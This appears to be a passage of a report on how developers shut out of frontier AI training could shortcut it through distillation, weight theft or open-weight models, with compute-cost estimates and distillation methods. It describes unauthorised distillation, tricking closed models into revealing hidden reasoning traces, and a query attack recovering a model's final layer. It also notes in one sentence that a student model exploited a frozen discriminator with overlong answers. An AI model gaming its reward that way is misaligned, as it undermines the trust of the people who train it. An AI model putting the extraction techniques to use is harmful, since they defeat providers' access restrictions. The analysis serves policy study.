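# Distillation, weight theft and open releases as shortcuts to frontier AI for excluded developers

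## Training a frontier model, and who is shut out of it

Distillation, weight theft and the reuse of openly released models are three ways to get a capable AI model without doing all the work of training one. They matter most to developers who cannot do that work themselves because a law forbids it, they cannot buy enough chips, or the leading companies refuse them as customers. How close these developers can get to the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) depends partly on how much training costs and which of those costs they can avoid by copying.

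### Weights, training and compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The weights are the numbers that determine how the function behaves, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training finds good values for the weights, which are then stored in a set of files. Anyone with those files, suitable software and enough chips can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original.

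Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computing power. The developer runs a vast amount of text, including much of the public internet, through the model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it still only continues text.

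Post-training makes that raw model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it to imitate chosen example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at tasks, such as a programming problem with a test that the code must pass, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. A weak base model limits what post-training can achieve. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the two phases as mutually reinforcing, because a model that starts out better solves more of the problems it is given in reinforcement learning and so learns from harder examples.

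Inference means running the finished model. Customers usually do this remotely through an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on the owner's servers.

Training and inference both use compute, which engineers count in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With 500 billion weights and 33 trillion tokens, training takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Running the same model takes about two FLOP per weight per token, or about a trillion FLOP for each token of an answer.

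### How big a frontier project is

Frontier models in 2026 take roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The New York Times put the figure for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares that with the 18 quintillion used to train GPT-1 in 2018, an increase of about fifty million times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

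Not every leading model is on that curve. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including post-training, and that many took considerably less. backslashN (2026) pointed out the figure in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, where another user replied that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded it.

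Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run by dividing its total FLOP by the FLOP one chip delivers in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. They assume an Nvidia H800 chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, of which pre-training uses 15 to 35 percent, at a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 percent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs roughly $170 million to $340 million. The same run would cost less on newer chips. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends much of that phase generating its attempts, which uses less of the chips' capacity.

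A few hundred million dollars is small beside what the leading companies spend. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Anthropic had access to computing capacity equal to 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and OpenAI 1.74 million. On the same assumptions, Anthropic could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four days using its whole fleet. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026. Epoch's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of Anthropic's future spending is already fixed. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in the company's stock-market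 prospectus, 70 percent of it non-cancellable.

So the final training run cannot be where most of the money goes.

### Where the money goes

A developer's compute bill has four main parts: research experiments, the final pre-training run, post-training, and running the model for users (inference). Epoch AI has broken down total expenses, which also include salaries and other costs, at three companies. At Anthropic in 2025, research and training compute took about 42 percent and inference about 28 percent, though these figures rest on press reports and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), two Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, had to publish audited detail. At MiniMax, research and training compute took about 45 percent of expenses and inference 12 percent in the first nine months of 2025. At Z.ai, research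 and training compute took 59 percent and inference 3 percent in the first half of that year.

Inference takes a larger share of compute at a company with many customers. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, whereas in 2024 research and training had the larger share.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of the research and training spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai went to final runs, the ones that produce the released models. For the two Chinese companies, they took reported spending on research compute over a year and estimated the training cost of the models each company released over a year starting one quarter later, because companies spend the money before they release the models. They count both pre-training and post-training as part of the final run, so the result does not separate the two.

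| Company | Research and training compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (training text written by models), tests of ideas that might not work, and models that were never released.

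The error bars on these shares are wide. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which plausibly cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12 percent, which is probably too low because the total still includes the research spending behind Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share may be smaller than the table shows. The shares also measure dollars, and experiments probably account for less of the FLOP than of the spending because they stall, crash and sit idle more than final runs do. None of these uncertainties comes close to making final runs the larger part of spending or FLOP at any of the three companies.

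The final run is therefore only the most visible expense a copier could avoid. If most of the research budget goes on finding out what works, someone who learns the answer from the leader could in principle reach the same place for a fraction of the original cost. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier should then need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, but both followers still spent far more on other research than on final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes this as a sign that learning from the leaders has not let them cut out the experiments. They might also have spent the savings on other experiments, and the accounts don't show which explanation is right.

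At the prices above, a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost more than MiniMax spent on all its research compute in a year.

### Who is shut out

A consolidation regime would confine frontier training to one authorised project or a few. It could be a treaty, a national licensing law or an international laboratory. Its advocates argue that developers who fear being overtaken have a motive to cut safety work short, while a project without close rivals could pause to check for safety problems. They add that inspectors can watch a few sites more closely than dozens, and that each additional holder of a dangerous model might misuse it, lose control of it or let it leak. Critics answer that such a regime would place enormous power in very few hands. Excluding other developers would also give them a strong reason to look for another way to obtain a frontier model.

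Many proposals for international control of AI rely on the fact that training takes large clusters of chips, which are hard to hide. The reasoning behind Plan A, as backslashN describes it, is that researchers could safely publish advances in algorithms as long as someone monitors every cluster big enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that if frontier models need only 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train them, or may be already. That worry is reasonable about states and large companies, but it applies less to small developers, who would struggle to pay for even one such run, let alone the experiments before it.

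No consolidation regime exists, so the evidence on what outsiders can do comes from developers whom other measures already shut out, most of them Chinese. American export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. CNAS says these controls have left Chinese developers with a large and growing deficit in computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic also decline to serve users in China. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's figures.

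These developers are an imperfect stand-in for outsiders under a consolidation regime. The American measures do not prohibit a Chinese company from training as large a model as it can, and the models it would like to copy are sold in most of the world, so it can reach them through resellers and false accounts. A strict regime might remove both advantages. Epoch notes that frontier companies could keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers, which would deny outsiders the outputs they need for distillation. Present evidence therefore probably overstates how much distillation would help an outsider under such a regime. It is harder to guess whether the evidence overstates or understates how much weight theft would help, since there would be fewer targets, presumably better guarded, but each would be worth more to a thief.

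### Three shortcuts, told apart

What separates the three routes is the thing that the copier obtains.

In distillation, the copier sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The teacher's weights stay on their owner's servers. The technique is ordinary and often legitimate. Companies use it to make small versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for it. It becomes unauthorised distillation when the teacher's owner forbids it or has denied the copier access. American policy documents call this "adversarial distillation".

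In weight theft, the copier steals a model's secret weights by breaking into the owner's systems or recruiting someone inside. The copier then has the model itself, and can run it or train it further without the owner's cooperation.

The third route is to obtain published weights. Some developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, usually under a licence that allows further training. This involves no theft and often breaks no rules, but the copier is limited to models that developers have chosen to release.

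Developers can easily combine these routes. A developer can, for example, download an open-weight model and train it on the answers of a stronger closed model. CNAS points out that the gains from distillation can also spread, because once one Chinese developer publishes the weights of a distilled model, others can distil from it freely.

Outsiders can also catch up in other ways, and people can easily mistake the results for those of distillation or theft. One way is to copy published ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering) within months of OpenAI's first. Another is to hire people who know the leaders' methods. Ideas and staff can spare a developer some experiments,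 but it must still train the model itself, and Epoch observes that the leaders also gain ideas and staff from others.

Smuggling chips and renting foreign data centres give an outsider more compute to train with, while the three shortcuts reduce how much it needs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Distillation does a little of both, because the teacher's data centres generate the answers, leaving the copier's own chips free for other uses.

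The table below sets the three routes against the four parts of the compute bill, taking each route on its own.

| Part of the bill | Distillation (answers) | Weight theft (secret weights) | Open release (published weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research experiments | Some, mainly the search for good training data and methods | Those behind the stolen model, but not those for a successor | Those behind the released model, but not those for a successor |
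| Final pre-training run | Little; the student still needs a pre-trained base | All of it | All of it, up to the level of the released model |
| Post-training | Much of the example data, and part of the reinforcement learning | All of it, if the thief takes the finished version | All or most, if the developer releases the finished version |
| Chips to run the model | None, though a smaller student is cheaper to run | None | None |

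## How a model learns from another model's answers

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. Engineers often got their best results from one very large neural network, or from averaging the predictions of several, but these were too slow and expensive to offer to many users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed that a small network could gain most of a large one's skill by learning to reproduce its outputs. They worked at Google and had full access to the large network, so they could see anything it computed. A developer who copies a rival's model through an API sees much less and has to use different methods.

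### Matching a teacher's probabilities

A network that chooses among several outputs first computes a raw score for each, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of output i, and T is a setting called the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose three outputs have logits of 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the two less likely outputs now have higher probabilities.

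The probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers are useful to the student because they show how the teacher generalises, which the correct label alone does not. In Hinton and colleagues' example, an image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of it being a carrot.

To train the student, the developer runs the same inputs through both networks at the same raised temperature and adjusts the student to reduce the cross-entropy between them:

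L = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

The q values are the teacher's probabilities and the p values the student's, and the loss is lowest when the two sets match. If the developer also knows the correct answers, they can add a second term that rewards the student for getting them right at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving the second term a much lower weight. Because a higher temperature shrinks the adjustments from the first term by a factor of about T², they multiplied the first term by T² to preserve the balance between the two. The finished student runs at temperature 1.

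In an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on the test images. The same network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match a larger network's outputs at temperature 20. The larger network made 67.

A language model outputs tokens, so the teacher supplies a probability for every possible token at each position in a text, and the student's loss is the sum of the losses at each position. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that reducing this loss is equivalent to reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

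### What an API gives instead

The calculation needs the teacher's probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually means tens of thousands of numbers for each token of text. Commercial APIs return the text and, at most, probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. The two models must also divide text into tokens in the same way, or their probabilities will not refer to the same tokens. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, concludes that distillation in the original sense is impossible through an API. Lambert thinks what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data.

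The usual substitute dates from 2016, when Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush proposed sequence-level distillation. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of a course on post-training, derives it in a few lines. Matching the teacher's probabilities over whole answers would mean summing over every possible answer, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. So the developer lets the teacher write one likely answer, u, and treats it as the only one. The loss becomes

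L = −Σⱼ log p(uⱼ | prompt, u₁ … uⱼ₋₁)

which is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning. The student reads the prompt and the answer so far, predicts the next token, and adjusts towards the token that the teacher wrote. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, calls this the standard baseline for teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude.

Text still contains information about the teacher's preferences, but each sample contains less of it than the full probabilities do. With the probabilities from the earlier example, a sampled answer shows one of the three tokens, and the rarest appears about once in sixty samples. The full probabilities show it immediately. Given enough samples, a student trained on text is trained toward the same target as one trained on the full probabilities, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical article from the American AI company Thinking Machines.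 Copying from text is less efficient, however, and a copier who collects only one answer per question also sees few of the alternatives.

Distillation changes the student's weights, so the effect carries over to questions that nobody put to the teacher. A cache of the teacher's replies would help only when someone repeated a question. Hinton and colleagues tested an extreme case by removing every 3 from the digits they used for distillation. The student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test once they had corrected its bias against that answer. It had presumably learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave them when classifying other digits. A developer copying a model from its text output would mostly lack this information.

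Distillation does not give the copier the teacher's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with under $20 of queries, but the attack has never recovered deeper layers. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) shows on toy models that many different sets of weights below the final layer give identical outputs, so a copier cannot tell them apart from queries alone.

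### What a copier can take

A model's answers are the simplest thing to collect from it, and developers use them for supervised fine-tuning. The datasets have grown quickly. Stanford's Alpaca, an early example from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training reasoning, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, by Lambert's figures. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that good prompts are now often harder to get than answers, especially prompts that come with a working environment in which a model can later practise the task.

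On hard problems, a student model learns more from reasoning traces than from bare answers. A final answer of "21" gives the student a token or two to imitate, whereas a trace shows the intermediate steps, including false starts and corrections. Copiers use traces in supervised fine-tuning and in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training in which developers train the model on selected material. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay sceptical of the larger claims for distillation, still calls synthetic data from frontier models an excellent way to get reasoning started, particularly early in mid-training. Most providers of closed models now hide the traces, so copiers try to trick the models into revealing them or turn to open-weight models, which show their full traces.

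A teacher can also write new tasks and entire synthetic datasets, such as textbook-style explanations, programming exercises or records of an AI agent using tools. Developers can use these at any phase of training. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of Chinese papers, patents and company documents published by AsiaOne, gives two examples. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

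A copier can also use the teacher to clean data it already has, by having it pick out duplicates, junk and mistakes. According to CNAS, this can be done before pre-training, to remove bad documents, and before supervised fine-tuning, where a strong model can catch subtle errors of reasoning. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, passing a 33-trillion-token pre-training corpus through an API would cost $33 million, so a copier would probably use the teacher only on a small, valuable part of it.

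Finally, the teacher can grade the student's attempts, which need a score in reinforcement learning. A simple program can score arithmetic, or code that has good tests, but some tasks need a highly capable judge. CNAS gives the example of translating an entire codebase into another programming language while keeping every feature. A copier can send attempts to the teacher during training, or buy a set of grades in advance and use them to train its own grading model, usually called a reward model. Lambert estimates that having a person judge which of two answers is better costs $1 to $10 or more, while having an AI do it costs less than a cent.

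### An example: from o1 to Qwen

The Reuters review also describes a project that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published themselves. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how far simple distillation could reproduce o1, OpenAI's first family of reasoning models. They wrote that other groups were using distillation this way without saying so.

The team began with olympiad-level mathematics problems and kept those with a numerical answer. GPT-4o mini rewrote the existing solutions to be longer and more detailed, and a first round of supervised fine-tuning on these got the student used to the format. A second round used solutions from o1. Because the o1 models showed only a summary of their reasoning, the team prompted o1-mini, a smaller model in the family, to expand the summary. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce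 o1, reports that the student was trained on this approximation of the full reasoning.

After training on tens of thousands of these examples, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its teacher, o1-mini, solved 21. That comparison is more useful than the one emphasized in the paper's abstract, with o1-preview, which solved 12, only one fewer than the Qwen model.

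The figures that Reuters quotes come from a second experiment. The team selected about 5,000 o1 outputs that contained reflection and self-correction, had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese, and assembled 10,750 examples in the two languages. They then fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on these examples, which were all mathematical, but tested it mostly on other kinds of tasks.

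| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning questions from Auto-J, rated by experts | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning questions from LIMA, rated by experts | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false premises (Chinese) | 89.70 | 92.65 |
| Short factual questions, SimpleQA | 10.58 | 10.41 |
| Short factual questions, Chinese SimpleQA | 47.08 | 45.76 |
| General factual questions, ChineseFactEval | 69.08 | 62.65 |
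| Safety, Flames | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Safety, WildSafety | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The student learned a way of working but no new facts. It planned more thoroughly and challenged more false assumptions, but it also invented web searches and their results, which lowered its factual scores. This fits a 2023 finding, cited by Thinking Machines, that students can learn a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. The expert ratings call for some caution because three people judged only 50 questions from each source, and longer, more careful-looking answers may have impressed them. Still, fewer than 11,000 examples visibly changed a 72-billion-parameter model, but only because Alibaba had already paid for the pre-training.

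A distilled model can surpass its teacher if the developer filters the data well and adds further training. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, in large part thanks to good distillation from Opus. Huang and colleagues therefore went too far when they argued, after their own success with distillation, that a distilled model can never surpass its teacher. They also argued that researchers who rely on distillation will not learn to make advances themselves. An outsider has to be able to do the further training alone, and copying answers does not help with that.

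### When the teacher marks the student's own work

A student trained on a teacher's text practises continuing what the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue what it wrote itself. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it is in a situation that no training example covered, and it is more likely to go wrong again. In the worst case, a student that errs at a small rate ε when continuing the teacher's text has a total error proportional to εL² over an answer of L tokens, so doubling the length could quadruple the total error. This result comes from older work on imitation learning, and Lambert treats it as an analogy for language models, but it explains why compounding errors are worst in long reasoning.

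On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write ("on-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training). The student attempts a task. The teacher then reads the attempt and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have written that token itself. Each token gets the score

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

and the algorithm makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the score is about −2.3. If the teacher gave it 0.9, the score is about +0.6. On average, this procedure reduces the KL divergence measured from student to teacher, the reverse of the direction in Hinton's method. It pushes the student to stop doing what the teacher would not do.

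Thinking Machines compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only whether you won. Training on a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having someone mark each of your moves. In one of the company's examples, a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows from the text before it.

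The method is efficient, as the next section explains, but it needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can get these probabilities by running the text through the teacher once. An API that returns only text does not provide them. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds the method in the published recipes of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teachers are usually other versions of the same model. Typically the developer trains separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distils them into one. A Chinese developer that reports using distillation may therefore be describing work done entirely in-house.

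How closely a teacher is related to its student seems to matter, apart from how capable the teacher is. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 54.5 percent on the 2026 AIME. On-policy distillation from a mathematics specialist trained from that same model raised the score to 65.3 percent. When they instead used Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics, the score fell to 51.6 percent, below the original score. With a different version of the loss, training collapsed and the score dropped below 1 percent. The larger model's probabilities were initially about five times as far from the student's as the specialist's were, so its feedback was mostly penalties, with little indication of what to do instead.

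Alibaba successfully trained its small Qwen3 models on-policy with a larger teacher. But Thinking Machines got slightly better results teaching Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3-8B, the finished model of the same size, than with the 32-billion-parameter version. These teachers all came from the student's own model family. A rival's model would presumably suit the student less well, even if its owner revealed its output probabilities.

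Training on another model's text runs into a milder form of this difficulty. Lambert reports that open research projects have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model is often the best teacher. Song and Zheng describe a similar pattern in pre-training: for a student of fixed size and training budget, a better teacher helped up to a point and then made the student worse. Access to the strongest model is therefore less useful to a small student than it might seem.

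Researchers have looked for ways to train a student without the teacher's probabilities. One method asks the teacher to grade each of the student's attempts in words, but *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) notes that the repeated queries make this expensive. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected 200,000 answers from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in a single round and trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell them apart from the student's. The student earned rewards for answers that the discriminator classified as the teacher's. The researchers kept training both models together. When they froze the discriminator, the student soon learned to exploit it with very long answers.

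Their 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before distillation and 52.1 after it on a set of chat questions graded by GPT-4o. Its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, and a student fine-tuned on the same answers in the ordinary way scored 50.6. The test barely separates a small open model from one of OpenAI's, so it cannot show whether harder skills would carry over, although they describe the student as comparable to its teacher. Their method also beat ordinary fine-tuning for all five students they tried, which is better evidence that it works. It did so even on types of question outside the training data, where ordinary fine-tuning barely helped the three Qwen students and sometimes made them slightly worse.

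### Why reinforcement learning is hard to borrow

Reinforcement learning encourages what worked in a model's attempts and discourages what failed, so the attempts have to come from the model being trained, at roughly its current level. Discouraging another model's failures does little for a student that would have failed differently. Training on that model's successes is useful, but it is just supervised fine-tuning again.

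This means reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, even for a copier. Most of it goes to generating the attempts, which, according to Interconnects, "can't be generations from another model". Ma and colleagues used about 150,000 attempts, each up to 65,536 tokens long, to train one software-engineering specialist from their 30-billion-parameter research model. That is as much as 10 billion tokens for a single skill in a model far below the frontier.

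A copier can use a teacher model's traces to give the student a better start, and can also have the teacher write the tasks and grade the results. CNAS counts grading among the four main methods of unauthorised distillation, but Lambert argues that grades from frontier models are a messy signal, that nobody could afford to have the strongest models grade every attempt in a large run, and that the cases Anthropic has reported involved very few samples. Both views can be right, because buying a few thousand expert grades to train a reward model is cheap and plausibly useful, whereas having a closed frontier model judge every one of several million long attempts would be slow, expensive and easy for its owner to notice.

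Lambert concludes from this that distillation matters less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers once supplied most of the improvement over a base model, but it is now the first step in a long process. Distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has no data of its own, such as research-level physics.

It is easier to copy the results of another developer's reinforcement learning than to reproduce the process. DeepSeek transferred some of its R1 model's reasoning skill to small Qwen and Llama models by fine-tuning them on R1's traces alone. If the teacher's weights are public and the two models are closely enough related, on-policy distillation can transfer such skills more thoroughly. An outsider can then skip part of the reinforcement learning, but only up to the level of a model that someone else has trained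 and released.

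## How much computing distillation saves

Estimates of how much computing distillation saves range from a factor of about three to more than 2,000, mostly because people measure different things. Some mean that distillation can add a skill to an already pre-trained model with little compute, and the evidence for this is good. Others mean that it lowers the total compute needed for a given level of broad ability, for which the evidence is patchy. A few treat it as a substitute for frontier training, for which the evidence is thin.

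### Adding a skill to a finished model

The clearest public example comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained its reasoning model R1, then used about 800,000 examples from that work to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Roughly three quarters of the examples were worked solutions in mathematics, code, science and logic. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It did no reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

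| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (for comparison) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

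All scores are percentages. MATH-500 is an easier mathematics test than AIME, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME and nine on GPQA. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but its 33.8 percent on GPQA is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Small students seem to be limited by knowledge before they are limited by method. The results for DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student are consistent with this, since it scored slightly lower than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on AIME (70.0) but higher on GPQA (65.2).

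The Llama student started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which scored 22.5 percent on AIME and 46.7 percent on GPQA, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning on R1's examples therefore added about 47 points on competition mathematics and 18 on science.

This took very little training. DeepSeek's dataset had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens for the pre-training of the Qwen2.5 models, about 4,000 times as many. DeepSeek went over its data two or three times, so by the 6ND rule the 32-billion student needed

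6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × (2 to 3) ≈ 2 × 10²¹ FLOP

That computing would cost around $5,000 on an H800 chip that rents for $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its peak speed. DeepSeek puts the cost of producing the examples at another $10,000.

DeepSeek also trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts at each step. The resulting model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled model, and it scored lower on the other three tests too. For a developer with access to a good teacher model's reasoning, distillation takes less compute to bring a mid-sized model up to that standard.

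Epoch AI writes in a note to its essay that DeepSeek used the teacher's token probabilities, but the *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on written examples. An outsider could therefore use the same method with any model whose reasoning traces it managed to collect.

Distillation helps a student model less when it already has the skill being taught. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the output of the larger Qwen3-14B. The smaller model's score went from 68.4 to 67.8 percent on MATH-500 and fell from 94.5 to 91.5 on a coding test. The two models come from the same family, so the student may already have learned most of what the teacher could teach it.

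### What the base model had already cost

The $5,000 covers only the last step, fine-tuning. Pre-training a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over a thousand times as much computing as the fine-tuning.

R1 has an expensive base of its own, DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

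6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The best Qwen student therefore rests on slightly more pre-training than its teacher, R1. It takes less storage than R1, but nobody got R1's ability from less pre-training. Alibaba had paid for the student's base model and DeepSeek for R1's.

The claim that DeepSeek built a leading model for under $6 million also comes from the V3 report. The report counts 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, of which 2.664 million went to pre-training, 119,000 to extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 to post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total is $5.576 million. According to the report, this covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure is a notional rent, it also leaves out salaries and the price of the 2,048-chip cluster. At the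 three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final training runs took roughly 10 to 23 percent of research and training spending. If V3's final run took the same share, that spending would have totaled between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the shares cover a year of releases at other companies.

DeepSeek reports that turning V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, including the fine-tuning data and R1-Zero, a predecessor trained purely with reinforcement learning (RL). Distilling R1 would let a copier skip this work but not the training of the base model, which cost about 19 times as much, counting only final training runs. Experiments would add to both costs, and the computing used for RL has grown a great deal since early 2025, so the gap is probably smaller for a current model.

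The claimed 2,000-fold saving comes from leaving out the compute used to pre-train the base model. Wani and colleagues at Lenovo compared the pre-training of Qwen3-8B (1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP) with the distillation of R1 into that same model (8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP). They assumed 750 tokens per example, about a seventh of the figure in DeepSeek's table, but they also counted all 685 billion of the teacher's weights for every token, when it uses about 37 billion. Correcting both numbers and assuming two or three passes over the data gives between 7 and 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the distillation, so the errors roughly cancel. But the distilled model is Qwen3-8B with some further training, so its total compute is the pre-training plus the distillation, a fraction of a percent more than Qwen3-8B alone.

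### Broad ability for less compute

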